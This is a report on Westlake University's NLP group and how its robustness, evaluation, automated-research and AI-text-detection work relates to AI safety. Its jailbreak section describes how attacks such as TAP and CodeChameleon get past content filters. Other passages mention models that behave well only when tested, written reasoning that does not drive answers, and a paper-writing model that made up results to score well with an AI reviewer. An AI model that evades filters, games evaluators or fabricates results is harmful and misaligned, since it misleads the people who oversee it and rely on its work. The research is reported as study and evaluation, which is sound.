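# Westlake University's NLP Group and AI Safety Research in China

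## The group, its former members and the terms used for its research

WestlakeNLP is a research laboratory at Westlake University in Hangzhou, in eastern China. It works on natural language processing, which means getting computers to read, translate and write human language. Most of that work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The laboratory opened in September 2018 under Yue Zhang (张岳), who still runs it.

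WestlakeNLP is a university group of fairly ordinary size. On its homepage in June 2026, the group claimed more than 20 members, at least 12 doctoral graduates and over 300 publications. In February 2026, the page listed four postdocs, seven research assistants, ten doctoral students and some visitors. Its funding comes from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, national research programmes, state key-laboratory schemes and companies.

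According to Westlake University's official staff page, *Yue Zhang, Ph.D*, Zhang earned an undergraduate degree in computer science from Tsinghua University in 2003, then a master's (2006) and a doctorate (2009) from Oxford. Zhang was a postdoc at Cambridge from 2010 to 2012, then an assistant professor at the Singapore University of Technology and Design for six years. The master's thesis was on translating Chinese into English, and the doctoral thesis was on statistical processing of Chinese. Zhang's background is not in safety research, and Zhang does not present it as such.

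Westlake's School of Engineering employs a second Yue Zhang, an assistant professor who joined from a postdoc at the University of California, Los Angeles, according to the *Yue Zhang* profile on the researcher network Loop. Other researchers with the same name also publish on language models. Readers can safely attribute a paper to the laboratory head only when its co-authors or a printed affiliation tie it to the group.

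The June 2026 homepage lists the group's work under six headings: large language models, machine translation, information extraction (pulling facts and events out of text), "AI Scientist", general intelligence, and AI for science. Safety is not among them, and the page describes no safety programme. The closest entry is the line under large language models, which reads "Reasoning, alignment, evaluation, and out-of-distribution generalization". Out-of-distribution generalization is how well a model performs on text unlike its training text. The February version mentioned reasoning and out-of-distribution generalization but not "alignment" or "evaluation".

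The word "alignment" is weak evidence that a paper is about safety. Safety researchers use it to mean making a system's aims match what people want, including when the system is powerful enough for a mismatch to be dangerous. In everyday machine learning, it often means only training a model to give answers people prefer, which improves the product. Yafu Li, a former doctoral student of Zhang's, lists a paper with "On-the-Fly Alignment" in its title under reasoning rather than under the separate heading for trustworthy AI.

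### Automated science

"AI Scientist" is the newest and most ambitious of the group's main lines of work. The aim is to have language models do research: read the literature, propose an idea, test it, write it up and review the result.

In *CycleResearcher*, Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a writer model to produce machine-learning papers and a reviewer model to grade them. The reviewer was trained on reviews of 4,189 papers from the conference ICLR. The writer produced three drafts for each list of references, the reviewer scored them, and the writer was then trained to prefer the best draft to the worst. This cycle was repeated. To save time, nobody ran any experiments and the writer made up its results, as Weng and colleagues state openly.

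The papers scored 5.36 in simulated review, between human preprints at 5.24 and accepted papers at 5.69, but the model that wrote them had been trained to score well with a simulated reviewer. When the group later used a different reviewing model on six papers from the smallest version of CycleResearcher, it gave them an average of 3.75 and accepted none. The two scores are not directly comparable because the samples and graders differ, but the lower score is still a good reason to treat the first with caution.

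The successor does run experiments. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepScientist*, treat research as a search problem in which every test is expensive. The system keeps a database of published methods and of its own past attempts. From this it generates new ideas, and a language model gives each one three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness (v_u), quality (v_q) and how much would be learned by trying it (v_e). The system then picks the idea with the highest value of

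w_u·v_u + w_q·v_q + κ·v_e

where the two weights w reward ideas that already look good and κ rewards venturing into the unknown. A coding agent implements the winner. If the result beats the existing best method, other agents run further tests and write a paper. If it fails, the failure goes into the database and informs the next round.

Zhang's team gave the system three problems and 16 graphics processors for up to a month. It came up with about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which 21 worked. On the first problem, finding which agent in a team of AI agents caused a failure, accuracy rose from 16.67% to 47.46% in one setting. On the second, text generation became 1.9% faster. On the third, detecting machine-written text, the system started from Fast-DetectGPT, the group's own detector. The standard measure of how well a detector ranks machine text above human text rose from 0.800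 for the best earlier method to 0.863.

Weng and colleagues call this "fully autonomous", which is generous, since people chose the problems and reproduced the starting methods by hand, and three experts supervised the runs and filtered out hallucinations. Experts examined 300 failed attempts and found that about 60% had failed because of coding errors, so many ideas were never properly tested. Filtering the ideas did help, though. When the team tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, almost none succeeded. Three human reviewers gave the system's five papers an average score of 5.00, close to the 5.08 average for all submissions to ICLR in 2025. The group presented *DeepScientist* at ICLR in 2026.

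The work has a limited safety component. The team asked the system, running on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to develop computer viruses, and all the models refused. This result is useful, but it tests other companies' safety training. The request was also openly malicious, whereas a competent attacker would split the task into innocent-looking pieces. The team also uses a licence that bans harmful research and requires human supervision, and it has withheld the module that writes the papers to keep plausible but unchecked papers out of the literature. Withholding the module addresses academic standards more than dangerous capabilities.

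### Safety, security and trustworthiness

Is any of this AI safety? The answer depends on the term, and people use several of them loosely.

*Trustworthy AI* is a broad label for making models reliable, robust, fair and explainable, whether the possible harm is large or small. A model is robust if it still performs well when the input is altered or unfamiliar. For example, a pharmacy's chatbot lacks robustness if it gives a useless answer when a customer misspells the name of a painkiller.

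*AI security* means preventing attacks on AI systems, such as thieves copying a chatbot's weights (the billions of numbers that make up the trained model). Such a theft can happen even when the chatbot behaves as intended.

Finally, suppose a user asks how to poison a relative without being caught, and the chatbot explains. It did well by the standards of robustness, because it interpreted the question correctly and gave an accurate answer, but it helped someone do harm. *AI safety* is the prevention of harm done by or through AI systems. *Frontier AI safety* is narrower still, covering serious harm, by accident or misuse, from the most capable general-purpose models and from dangerous specialised ones. It would cover a model that could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, but hardly a pharmacy chatbot that repeats what is in any toxicology textbook.

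Robustness, security and safety overlap. A misspelt drug name that leads a model to give the wrong dose can kill someone, so that robustness failure is also a safety failure. Jailbreaks are prompts worded so that a model answers what it was trained to refuse. They are a security problem because they attack a system, and a safety problem because they are usually meant to get harmful help from it.

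The Chinese term 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*) can mean either AI safety or AI security, because *ānquán* covers both. A Chinese laboratory that says it works on this may be protecting servers or studying how to stop a model from helping with a bioweapon. A translator who picks one English word without looking at the laboratory's research is guessing.

### Where former members went

Most of the group's alumni went into ordinary academic and industrial careers. By February 2026 its graduates included assistant professors at the Harbin Institute of Technology (Shenzhen), Shenzhen University and Hainan University, and research scientists at Tencent AI Lab. Some had taken postdocs at Cambridge, Tsinghua and Pujiang Laboratory, also known as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute with its own safety programme. The group did not name the people who went to Pujiang.

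Yafu Li, who took a joint doctorate at Zhejiang University and Westlake under Zhang, was a postdoc at the Chinese University of Hong Kong as of March 2026. Li's selected papers include nine on reasoning and four under "Trustworthy AI". One of those four is clearly about safety and has models reason over safety and behavioural limits before they answer. The others cover machine-written text, what happens when a model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, and hallucination (fluent but false output). A paper listed under reasoning, on how better reasoning can make models worse at following instructions, also bears on control. Li works mostly on capability, with a real sideline in safety.

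The hallucination survey also illustrates the name problem. Its first author is named Yue Zhang, and its co-authors include Li and Leyang Cui, another former student. A laboratory head would normally be listed last, but the last author here is someone else. The name Yue Zhang also comes first on a 2025 paper about reducing hallucination, listed on the *Leyang Cui* page of the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers. This Yue Zhang is probably a namesake of the group's head, and neither paper should count towards the group without better evidence.

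Cui has a clear link to the group. Underline's *Leyang Cui*, a speaker biography from the end of Cui's doctorate, names Zhang as adviser and lists sequence labelling, parsing and chatbots as research interests. Li later worked with Cui during an internship at Tencent AI Lab. The method in the 2025 paper on which Cui is second author makes a copy of a model hallucinate more, then steers the original model away from what the copy would write. This work falls under trustworthy AI and is some distance from frontier safety.

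Yulong Chen finished a doctorate on dialogue summarisation under Zhang in 2023 and has been a postdoc at Cambridge since January 2024, working on automatic fact-checking. Fitzwilliam College's *Yulong Chen* page confirms both the post and the supervision. Fact-checking guards against false information, whoever wrote it, so it counts as safety only under a wide definition. Chen still publishes with the group. The last three authors of a 2026 paper on building timelines of events from several documents, listed on the Anthology's *Yue Zhang* page, are Chen, Chen's Cambridge supervisor Andreas Vlachos and a Yue Zhang. Given the co-authors, this is almost certainly the Zhang who supervised Chen's doctorate.

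Cunxiang Wang was still a doctoral candidate in the group in March 2025, working on language models that look things up before answering. Jianhao Yan shared first authorship with Li on a 2025 paper about training models to reason better, with Zhang as last author. Xuefeng Bai's 2022 work with Zhang was on turning sentences into graphs of their meaning. All three were working on capabilities when they published this research.

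### Linyi Yang and the jailbreak study

The last of them, Linyi Yang, has the best claim to be a safety researcher. Yang listed University College London as an affiliation in November 2024 and the Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech), in Shenzhen, by December 2025. SUSTech's *Faculty* list has Yang as an assistant professor whose subjects are natural language processing, machine learning, generative AI and agents. Safety is not among those subjects either.

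Safety does appear in the papers. The Anthology's *Linyi Yang* page lists a 2024 study of "detoxifying" language models, with a test set covering nine kinds of unsafe output and a method that edits the parts of a model responsible for them. Yang and Yixuan Weng, who is first author on the two automated-science papers, also built a research agent that a user can pause, correct and restart at any point. But only one of the five 2026 papers on the page is about safety. The others deal with reasoning, memory, creativity and matching descriptions to images.

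*Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026. Yang is third of five authors, none of whom is at Westlake. Yuan Xin, Michael Backes and Xiao Zhang are at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and Dingfan Chen is at a Max Planck institute.

In the study, Xin and colleagues reasonably object that researchers who invent jailbreaks usually test them on models without the filters that companies use. One filter checks the user's request before it reaches the model, and another checks the answer before it reaches the user. So a jailbreak should count as a success only if it passes both checks and the answer is harmful. Xin and colleagues assembled 417 harmful requests in ten categories, paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic, and tried ten published attacks on seven models with six different filters.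 GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful.

The filters did well overall, though results varied by attack. An attack called TAP, which uses one language model to keep rewriting a request until another complies, worked 98% of the time on the open model Mistral-7B. LlamaGuard, a filter from Meta, missed 8% of the TAP attempts, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 1%. CodeChameleon, which hides the request inside a programming task, got past OpenAI's moderation service in 64% of attempts on Mistral-7B, but o3 caught nearly all of them. The miss rates include attempts that would have failed even without a filter, so they overstate the remaining danger.

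The headline finding is that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. Here some care is needed, because one of the six, PromptGuard, flagged every one of the harmless requests too. A filter that blocks everything will of course catch every jailbreak. Throw it out and the finding mostly survives, thanks to o3 and LlamaGuard, but now there is a price:

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Time per sample |
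|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 seconds |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 seconds |
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 seconds |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 seconds |

The first two columns show results for plain requests with no jailbreak applied. The harmless requests were deliberately hard cases, such as a tutorial on the history of bomb technology or a poem about the Holocaust, so the error rate on normal traffic should be a good deal lower.

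A bigger limitation is that most of these attacks were designed to beat models without a filter. An attacker who knows about the filter will optimise against it, and the study provides little evidence of how well the filter would then work. The targets were also limited to small open models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o, all old by 2026. Still, this is safety research under any of the definitions above, because it measures whether a deployed system can be made to help with harm and the trade-offs of preventing that.

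## Robustness and evaluation research with Microsoft Research Asia

Between 2022 and 2024, Yue Zhang published at least seven papers with Jindong Wang and Xing Xie of Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), which some observers list among the key AI safety groups in China. Wei Ye of Peking University co-wrote six of them, and Ye's colleague Shikun Zhang co-wrote two. Five of the seven measure how reliable language models are or offer tools for doing so.

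Westlake's share of the work varied. Linyi Yang and Zhang led *GLUE-X* (2022), which tests models on text from new sources. Jindong Wang led *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023), written with Hu and colleagues. According to that paper's statement of contributions, Zhang took part from the start and reviewed and commented on the text, while others designed and ran the experiments.

Westlake and MSRA do not seem to have exchanged students or money. MSRA's interns on the ChatGPT study came from universities in Hong Kong and Shenzhen. Its intern on *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a study of altered instructions, came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yidong Wang of Peking University was an intern at Westlake while working on *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which trains one model to grade others. A Zhejiang provincial research programme and national foundations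 helped fund both GLUE-X and PandaLM, and neither paper's acknowledgements mention Microsoft. The papers show no sign of a formal agreement, so the tie looks like a set of personal research contacts.

Jindong Wang worked at MSRA until 2024 and has been an assistant professor at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, since January 2025. The university's *Jindong Wang* page lists the post. Wang's recruitment notice, *Prof Jindong Wang is recruiting fully funded PhD students Fall 2026*, also mentions an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. *KIEval* (2024), by Yu, Gao and colleagues, is the latest of the seven joint papers and gives Xie's affiliation as Microsoft Research.

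The collaboration seems to have stopped there. Neither Jindong Wang nor Xie co-authored any of the nine papers from 2025 and 2026 on the Anthology's *Linyi Yang* page. However, one person's publication list is weak evidence about the whole group.

### Altered text and unfamiliar text

Adversarial robustness is how well a model handles text that someone has altered to make it fail. In one test, ChatGPT had to decide whether a question about the best thing in Hong Kong meant the same as one about the best things in "Hog Kong", and it wrongly answered no.

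Out-of-distribution robustness is a model's ability to handle unaltered text from an unfamiliar source. A model that learned to tell praise from complaint in film reviews may misclassify reviews of phones and kettles.

GLUE-X tests the second kind. It is based on GLUE, a standard set of English comprehension tasks on which more than 20 models had already beaten the human score. Those scores overstated the models' ability, because the test sentences came from much the same sources as the training sentences. Yang and colleagues kept the training data and replaced the test data. For sentiment, a model trains on film reviews and then labels reviews from Yelp, Amazon and the Indian retailer Flipkart. The benchmark covers eight tasks, including judging grammar, spotting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It has 15 replacement test sets, or 13 according to the published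 abstract.

Yang and colleagues tested 21 models. They trained 19 of them on the tasks and gave GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 only a few examples in the prompt. The 19 trained models' average score fell by 20.05% of its original value when they were tested on new test sets instead of the original ones. The best of them, ELECTRA-large, dropped from 89.18 to 74.62. People who had seen a few examples from the original source scored 87.10 on the original test sets and 80.14 on the new ones. The human drop suggests that some of the new test sets were harder or had slightly different labels, so not all of the models' loss was a failure to generalise. Still, each of the 19 models lost at least 16%, compared with about 8% for people.

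Model size helped less than one might expect. The smallest version of a model called T5 lost 18.6%, and a version nearly four times as large lost 18.5%. Yang and colleagues also checked whether models relied on the same words as people when judging a review. RoBERTa-large came third on the new test data, but its reasons overlapped least with those people gave. Models can evidently get the right answer for reasons a person would not recognise, which an accuracy score does not show.

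### ChatGPT and altered instructions

The ChatGPT study followed in February 2023, when the chatbot was less than three months old and had no programming interface. ChatGPT was also unavailable in mainland China, so Hao Chen, a co-author in the United States, ran all the experiments on it. As a result, the test sets were small, covering nine tasks with a little over 2,000 examples, more than half of them from a single dataset.

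Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT with nine other models, without giving any of them extra training. They tested the models on altered text and reported an "attack success rate", which is in effect the share of altered examples that a model got wrong. ChatGPT had the lowest rate on all six classification sets, from 18.0% on pairs of questions to 55.3% on ANLI, a collection that people wrote to fool models. On sentiment it was wrong 39.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The results do not include scores for the unaltered sentences, so they cannot show how many of the errors the alterations caused.

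The results on unfamiliar text were less clear. On Flipkart reviews, ChatGPT scored 60.6 out of 100, level with DeBERTa, which has about 0.25% as many parameters by the study's figures. On medical cases with 50 possible diagnoses, it scored 20.2, against 19.6 for its closest rival and 4.0 for random guessing. Wang and colleagues chose these two datasets because they came out in 2022, after ChatGPT's training data ended. But product reviews and medical questions were already common online, and the researchers acknowledge that both subjects may have been familiar to the model.

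In PromptRobust, originally called PromptBench, the target was the instruction and not the text that the model has to process. This matters because a user often writes one instruction and applies it to thousands of documents, so one bad instruction can spoil the lot. Zhu and colleagues tried seven attacks on 13 datasets. The most damaging, BertAttack, replaces words in the instruction with others that fit the context, looking for changes that make the answers worse. They measured the damage as

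1 − (score with the altered instruction ÷ score with the original)

so a fall from 90% accuracy to 60% counts as a 33% drop. That happens to be the average for BertAttack, although the paper's introduction gives 39% for attacks of this type. Averaged over all seven attacks, the open model Vicuna lost 69%, ChatGPT 18% and GPT-4 8%.

GPT-4's figure overstates its robustness. Attacking it directly cost too much, so Zhu and colleagues reused instructions they had built to fool ChatGPT, and instructions built to fool one model often have little effect on another. *PromptBench* (2023), a later software library that took over the benchmark's original name, also ranks ChatGPT and GPT-4 as the most robust models under altered prompts.

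Zhu and colleagues present their altered instructions as imitations of ordinary mistakes, and at least 85% of the people they asked found the wording acceptable. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the software searches for wording that makes models perform worse, and a careless typist doesn't. The 33% figure is therefore closer to a bad case than to everyday use.

### A model that grades other models

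Sentiment labels are easy to mark. Open-ended requests, such as drafting a letter of complaint, have no single right answer, and hiring people to compare thousands of drafts is slow. Researchers therefore use judge models, which are language models that grade the answers of others. In 2023 this usually meant paying OpenAI and sending it the data. PandaLM was an attempt to build a judge that anyone could run on their own machines. Wang and colleagues trained it as follows:

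1. Five small open models answered the same instructions, which produced pairs of competing answers.
2. GPT-3.5 read each pair and chose the better answer or declared a tie. It also wrote a short reason and a reference answer of its own.
3. GPT-3.5 was sometimes swayed by the order of the answers, so the team swapped them and threw out pairs where the verdict changed. About 300,000 examples remained.
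4. The team trained Meta's LLaMA model to produce the same verdicts, reasons and reference answers.

When PandaLM judges a new pair, it also does so twice, with the answers swapped, and a contradiction counts as a tie.

Three trained annotators labelled the test pairs. PandaLM with 7 billion parameters agreed with the human label 59.3% of the time, compared with 63.0% for GPT-3.5 and 66.5% for GPT-4. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 66.9%. Wang and colleagues conclude that this version surpassed GPT-4, but its lead on this measure is about four pairs out of 999.

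None of these judges was very good. Always choosing the second answer would have scored 47%, and the team had already removed more than half of the original pairs, including those on which the annotators strongly disagreed. A version of the small judge trained only on verdicts also scored 47%, so the full version apparently did better because it also learned to give reasons and reference answers.

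To improve products, Wang and colleagues used the small judge to choose training settings for five models, then compared these models with versions trained with the standard settings. On 170 instructions, people preferred the models with the judge's settings in about 80 cases on average and the standard versions in 25.

### Memorised answers

A benchmark becomes unreliable once its questions and answers leak into a model's training data, a problem researchers call contamination. A model that has memorised "C" for question 14 can score as well as one that worked it out. KIEval addresses this by asking follow-up questions, much as an oral examiner would. For example, a model that correctly names carbon dioxide as the gas plants absorb to make sugar might next have to explain what would happen to a plant in a sealed jar, and then what would change in the dark.

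Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 in two roles. As "interactor", it took a benchmark question and the tested model's answer, then asked up to five rounds of follow-up questions. As "evaluator", it graded every reply from 1 to 4 for accuracy, logic, relevance, coherence and conciseness, and could end the conversation if the model went off topic or made things up. The final score is a weighted average in which round i of n has weight e^(−i/n), so early rounds count for more. On 100 samples, the overall grades correlated at 0.81 with those of human experts.

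To test whether the method exposes cheating, Yu and colleagues took the same LLaMA 2 model and leaked the answers to ARC-Challenge, a science test, into its training at different stages.

| Training | Score on ARC-Challenge | Score in follow-up dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No leaked answers | 52.8% | 66.3 |
| Answers leaked during fine-tuning | 69.8% | 56.1 |
| Answers leaked during pre-training | 76.8% | 51.2 |

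The models that had memorised answers gained up to 24 points on the test but lost up to 15 in conversation. Memorising clearly did not teach them the subject. The drop in conversation is harder to interpret because their replies also became less relevant and less concise, so the extra training may simply have damaged their ability to chat.

KIEval also raised doubts about a released model, Yi-6B. On a Chinese exam benchmark, Yi-6B scored 71.5% and GPT-3.5 scored 50.8%, but in the follow-up dialogue Yi-6B scored only 55.6 and GPT-3.5 scored 83.3. Yu and colleagues suspected contamination but had no proof. Contamination can also inflate scores on tests judged by a language model. Training a model on 80 examples from MT-Bench, a popular test marked by GPT-4, raised its score from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10.

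### What changed in 2025 and 2026

All of the models above are obsolete, but leaked answers remain a problem and now arise in a newer stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this stage, developers improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code, and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Older detectors look for text to which a model assigns suspiciously high probability. They work poorly here because the model learns from its own attempts and doesn't have to copy a fixed solution.

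Hongbo Zhang, Yang Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found a different trace of training data. (The group's head is the last author, and the fifth author has the same name.) As training goes on, a model's solutions to a given problem become more alike, even for problems it has never seen, but more so for those it trained on.

The detector has the model solve a problem 32 times. For each pair of solutions, it counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one to get a distance. It then takes each solution's distance to its nearest neighbour and averages the ten smallest. A low average suggests that the problem was in the training data. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so an outsider could use it on any model that shows its full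 reasoning.

Given a practised problem and a new one, the detector ranks them correctly about 70% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best older method and 50% for guessing. Rewording the problems barely reduced its performance. Zhang and colleagues overstate the result when they call it reliable, because at 70% a verdict on any single problem is unreliable. A consistent pattern across a whole benchmark would be stronger evidence.

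Problem difficulty may also partly explain the results on the public models. The practised problems came from training sets, while many of the new ones came from hard competitions, and hard problems may draw more varied attempts whether or not a model has seen them. In tests where the researchers controlled the training, the results ranged from 57% to 80%, so the signal does not seem to come from difficulty alone. The models were also fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

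The group also continued to build judge models. DeepReviewer, a 2025 model that reviews scientific papers, won 88% of comparisons with OpenAI's o1 and 80% with DeepSeek-R1, according to its abstract on the *Linyi Yang* page. These wins do not show that its reviews are correct, and the abstract lists invented reasoning among the faults of earlier AI reviewers.

Newer models still have robustness problems. A 2026 study that Yang co-wrote after leaving Westlake gave 18 models images with matching descriptions, then changed one detail in the description (a person or object, a relation, or a date). The models often relied on visual shortcuts and missed the change.

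A 2025 paper by Yang, Zhang and others addressed a question closer to safety: whether the reasoning a model writes down actually leads to its answer. They found that it often did not. Fine-tuning and training on human feedback weakened the link, and making the model larger was not enough to repair it. This makes it harder to catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning.

### Is reliability testing safety work?

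This research arguably counts as safety work because engineers cannot prevent a failure they have not measured. Wang and colleagues give the example of a fake-news detector that a malicious user evades by adding noise to an article. Safety filters have the same weakness and offer little protection if a synonym can fool them.

Contamination and unreliable judging can also distort safety evaluations. If a developer trains on the questions in a published safety test, a good result is no more meaningful than the 76.8% LLaMA scored by cheating. The jailbreak study by Xin and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify answers as harmful, so its findings are only as reliable as those classifications.

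Zhu and colleagues do not make this claim for their benchmark. They distinguish it from safety research because its prompts imitate honest mistakes rather than try to draw out harmful answers.

Critics can reply that average accuracy is weak evidence of whether a model has dangerous capabilities or intentions. A model can be robust and still help someone do harm, like the chatbot that explained how to poison a relative. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test would also pass GLUE-X easily. Catching it would take a different kind of experiment, such as comparing its behaviour with and without signs that anyone will check.

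The reply is persuasive about these benchmarks, but less so about the methods. A search for damaging wording becomes a jailbreak test when requests for help with a weapon replace the film reviews. The Westlake and MSRA researchers rarely took that step together. The clearest exception is the 2024 study on detoxifying language models, whose authors include Linyi Yang and Jindong Wang but not Zhang.

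## Detecting text written by language models

WestlakeNLP has worked on detecting machine-written text since at least 2023. This is the part of its research most obviously relevant to misuse, because fake news, sham reviews, phishing and plagiarism are easier when readers cannot tell that a machine wrote the text. Some observers classify detection as "systemic safety", which means protecting the society around a model.

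People are bad at distinguishing machine-written text from human writing. For *MAGE* (2023), Yafu Li, Qintong Li and colleagues paid linguistics students to judge whether texts were written by humans or machines. The students correctly identified 61% of the human texts and 48% of the machine ones, an average of 54.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. ChatGPT had the same average because it labelled nearly every text as human.

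Trained detectors learn from thousands of labelled examples and tend to fail on text unlike those examples. Zero-shot detectors do not need that training and use an existing language model to measure how predictable a text is.

### How Fast-DetectGPT works

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, built the zero-shot detector that most of the group's later detection work starts from. It appeared at ICLR in 2024, with Linyi Yang and Yue Zhang among its authors. The detector works as follows:

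1. A language model reads the passage and gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. The program adds up the logarithms of these probabilities to get the passage's log-probability. This is a negative number, and the closer it is to zero, the more predictable the passage.
2. At every position, the program draws other tokens that a model might have put there, given the same preceding text. By default it does this 10,000 times.
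3. It works out the log-probability of each set of alternatives, then the mean and standard deviation of them all.
4. It calculates the score:

(log-probability of the passage − mean for the alternatives) ÷ standard deviation for the alternatives

A passage that scores above a chosen threshold counts as probably machine-written. Suppose the alternatives have a mean of −24 and a standard deviation of 2. A passage at −20 scores (−20 + 24) ÷ 2 = 2.0, so its words are more predictable than the model's usual choices. A passage at −27 scores −1.5, so its words are less predictable. Bao and colleagues found that machine text typically scores around 3 and human text around 0.

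The comparison with alternatives matters because some passages are predictable whoever writes them. After "The doctor prescribed a course of", almost anyone would write "antibiotics", so the program should not treat that word as evidence that a language model wrote the text.

Machine text scores high because language models favour probable words, while people choose words to suit what they mean. The difference is largest among less probable words. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) compared human news articles with text from a Llama 3 model. Among the least probable 15% of tokens, the model's tokens were on average 9.7 times as probable as the human ones, compared with 1.4 times among the rest.

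Fast-DetectGPT is named after DetectGPT, the leading zero-shot detector at the time. DetectGPT makes about a hundred slightly reworded copies of a passage, and a model has to process each one separately because changing one word alters the predictions for all the words after it. Fast-DetectGPT considers alternatives for each word but always keeps the original text before it, so the model can compute all their probabilities in one pass. Fast-DetectGPT was 340 times faster on the same news texts, taking about 4 minutes instead of about 22 hours.

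It was also more accurate. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Bao and colleagues tested several detectors on news, stories and biomedical answers, using small open models as stand-ins for ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose probabilities they could not see:

| Detector | AUROC on ChatGPT text | AUROC on GPT-4 text |
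|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.962 | 0.906 |
| Average log-probability alone | 0.936 | 0.821 |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 0.935 | 0.885 |
| DetectGPT | 0.822 | 0.623 |

Bao and colleagues describe Fast-DetectGPT's improvement over DetectGPT as about 75%, meaning that it closed about 75% of the gap between DetectGPT's score and a perfect score, not that it gave 75% more correct answers. DetectGPT was also a weak baseline here. Averaging the log-probabilities, which researchers had done for years, scored much higher than DetectGPT and came close to Fast-DetectGPT on ChatGPT text.

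### Unfamiliar subjects and models

MAGE tests detectors under the conditions of the open internet, where it is unknown which model wrote a text, or whether any did. Li and colleagues took human texts from ten datasets, including Reddit arguments, Yelp reviews, news, stories, Wikipedia and scientific abstracts. They then had 27 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and others write counterparts. The models continued the first 30 words of a human text, and OpenAI's models also wrote on a given topic. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) still uses MAGE as a hard test and gives its size as 447,674 texts.

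The eight test settings get steadily harder. In the easiest, the detector sees one subject and one model, both familiar from training. The hardest combines new subjects, a new model and paraphrasing. The best detector was Longformer, a language model that Li and colleagues trained on labelled examples:

| Test setting | Human texts recognised | Machine texts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| One familiar subject, one familiar model | 97% | 96% |
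| All subjects and models, all familiar | 83% | 98% |
| Unfamiliar models | 83% | 90% |
| Unfamiliar subjects | 38% | 99% |
| Unfamiliar subjects, written by GPT-4 | 53% | 99% |
| The same texts after paraphrasing | 52% | 82% |

New subjects reduced the detector's performance far more than new models did. It misclassified 62% of the human texts on unfamiliar subjects as machine-written, and its errors were mostly on texts with predictable wording. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.92 when it could use the model that had written the text to 0.57 when the texts came from many models.

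Longformer failed on unfamiliar subjects partly because its threshold was wrong. Its AUROC there was still 0.93, which means it usually ranked machine text above human text. Li and colleagues reset the threshold using 0.1% of the data from those subjects, which in one case meant four texts. The average of the two recognition rates rose from 68% to 82%. On the GPT-4 texts it rose from 76% to 87%, and the team concluded that detection was feasible in practice. That may be true for estimating how much of a website is machine-written, but the detector still misjudged one human text in nine, which is far too many for accusing individuals.

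### Using the order of the words

Fast-DetectGPT computes a single score for a whole passage. If someone inserts a machine-written paragraph into a human-written essay, the human-written paragraphs may offset its effect on the score.

Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Text is Non-Stationary*, tried to solve this with "temporal tomography". The method treats the surprise of successive tokens as a signal, like a sound recording. A wavelet transform measures how strongly the signal fluctuates at each point and on each scale, from neighbouring words to whole paragraphs. The method totals the fluctuations in three bands, and a small classifier uses these totals to decide whether a language model wrote the text.

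In a sample of 200 documents, the shift between the first and second halves was 73.8% larger in machine text than in human text. On the RAID benchmark, the method's AUROC was 0.855, compared with 0.792 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.828 for the best competitor, a trained detector named RADAR. On paraphrased texts from the HART benchmark, the method scored 0.812, while three competing zero-shot detectors scored about 0.71.

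There are good reasons to doubt these results. The classifier was trained on labelled texts from each benchmark, which gave it an advantage over the zero-shot detectors it was compared with. The three totals also sum fluctuations over the whole text, so they lose the position of the odd paragraph, which the method was meant to preserve. Worse, the same 24 scores appear in two of the paper's tables, once for Spanish and Arabic news and once for news and arXiv papers, so at least one set of labels must be wrong.

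DeepScientist, the group's automated researcher, is the first author of this paper and did about 95% of the work, including the experiments and the writing. Weng and colleagues warn on the first page that the paper may contain misleading conclusions. The duplicated scores are an example of what human supervisors can miss.

In *When AI Settles Down*, Sun, Bao and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach and applied it more carefully. The Anthology's *Yue Zhang* page lists the paper in the Findings of EMNLP 2026. Sun and colleagues analysed more than 120,000 texts and found that the surprise of successive words fluctuates less as a machine text goes on. On the EvoBench benchmark, the average jump in surprise from one token to the next fell by 27% between the first and second halves of machine texts, but by only 10% in human texts. On MAGE, the falls were 17% and 8%. This is probably because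 a model's predictions narrow as the preceding text grows, while a human writer keeps choosing unexpected words.

The detector uses only the second half of a text. It measures how much the jumps in surprise between neighbouring tokens vary in size, and how much surprise varies within windows of 20 tokens. It adds the two figures, and a low total suggests that a machine wrote the text. Its AUROC was 0.834 on EvoBench and 0.716 on MAGE, compared with 0.799 and 0.697 for Fast-DetectGPT. Adding the two detectors' scores raised the AUROC to 0.854 on EvoBench and 0.752 on MAGE.

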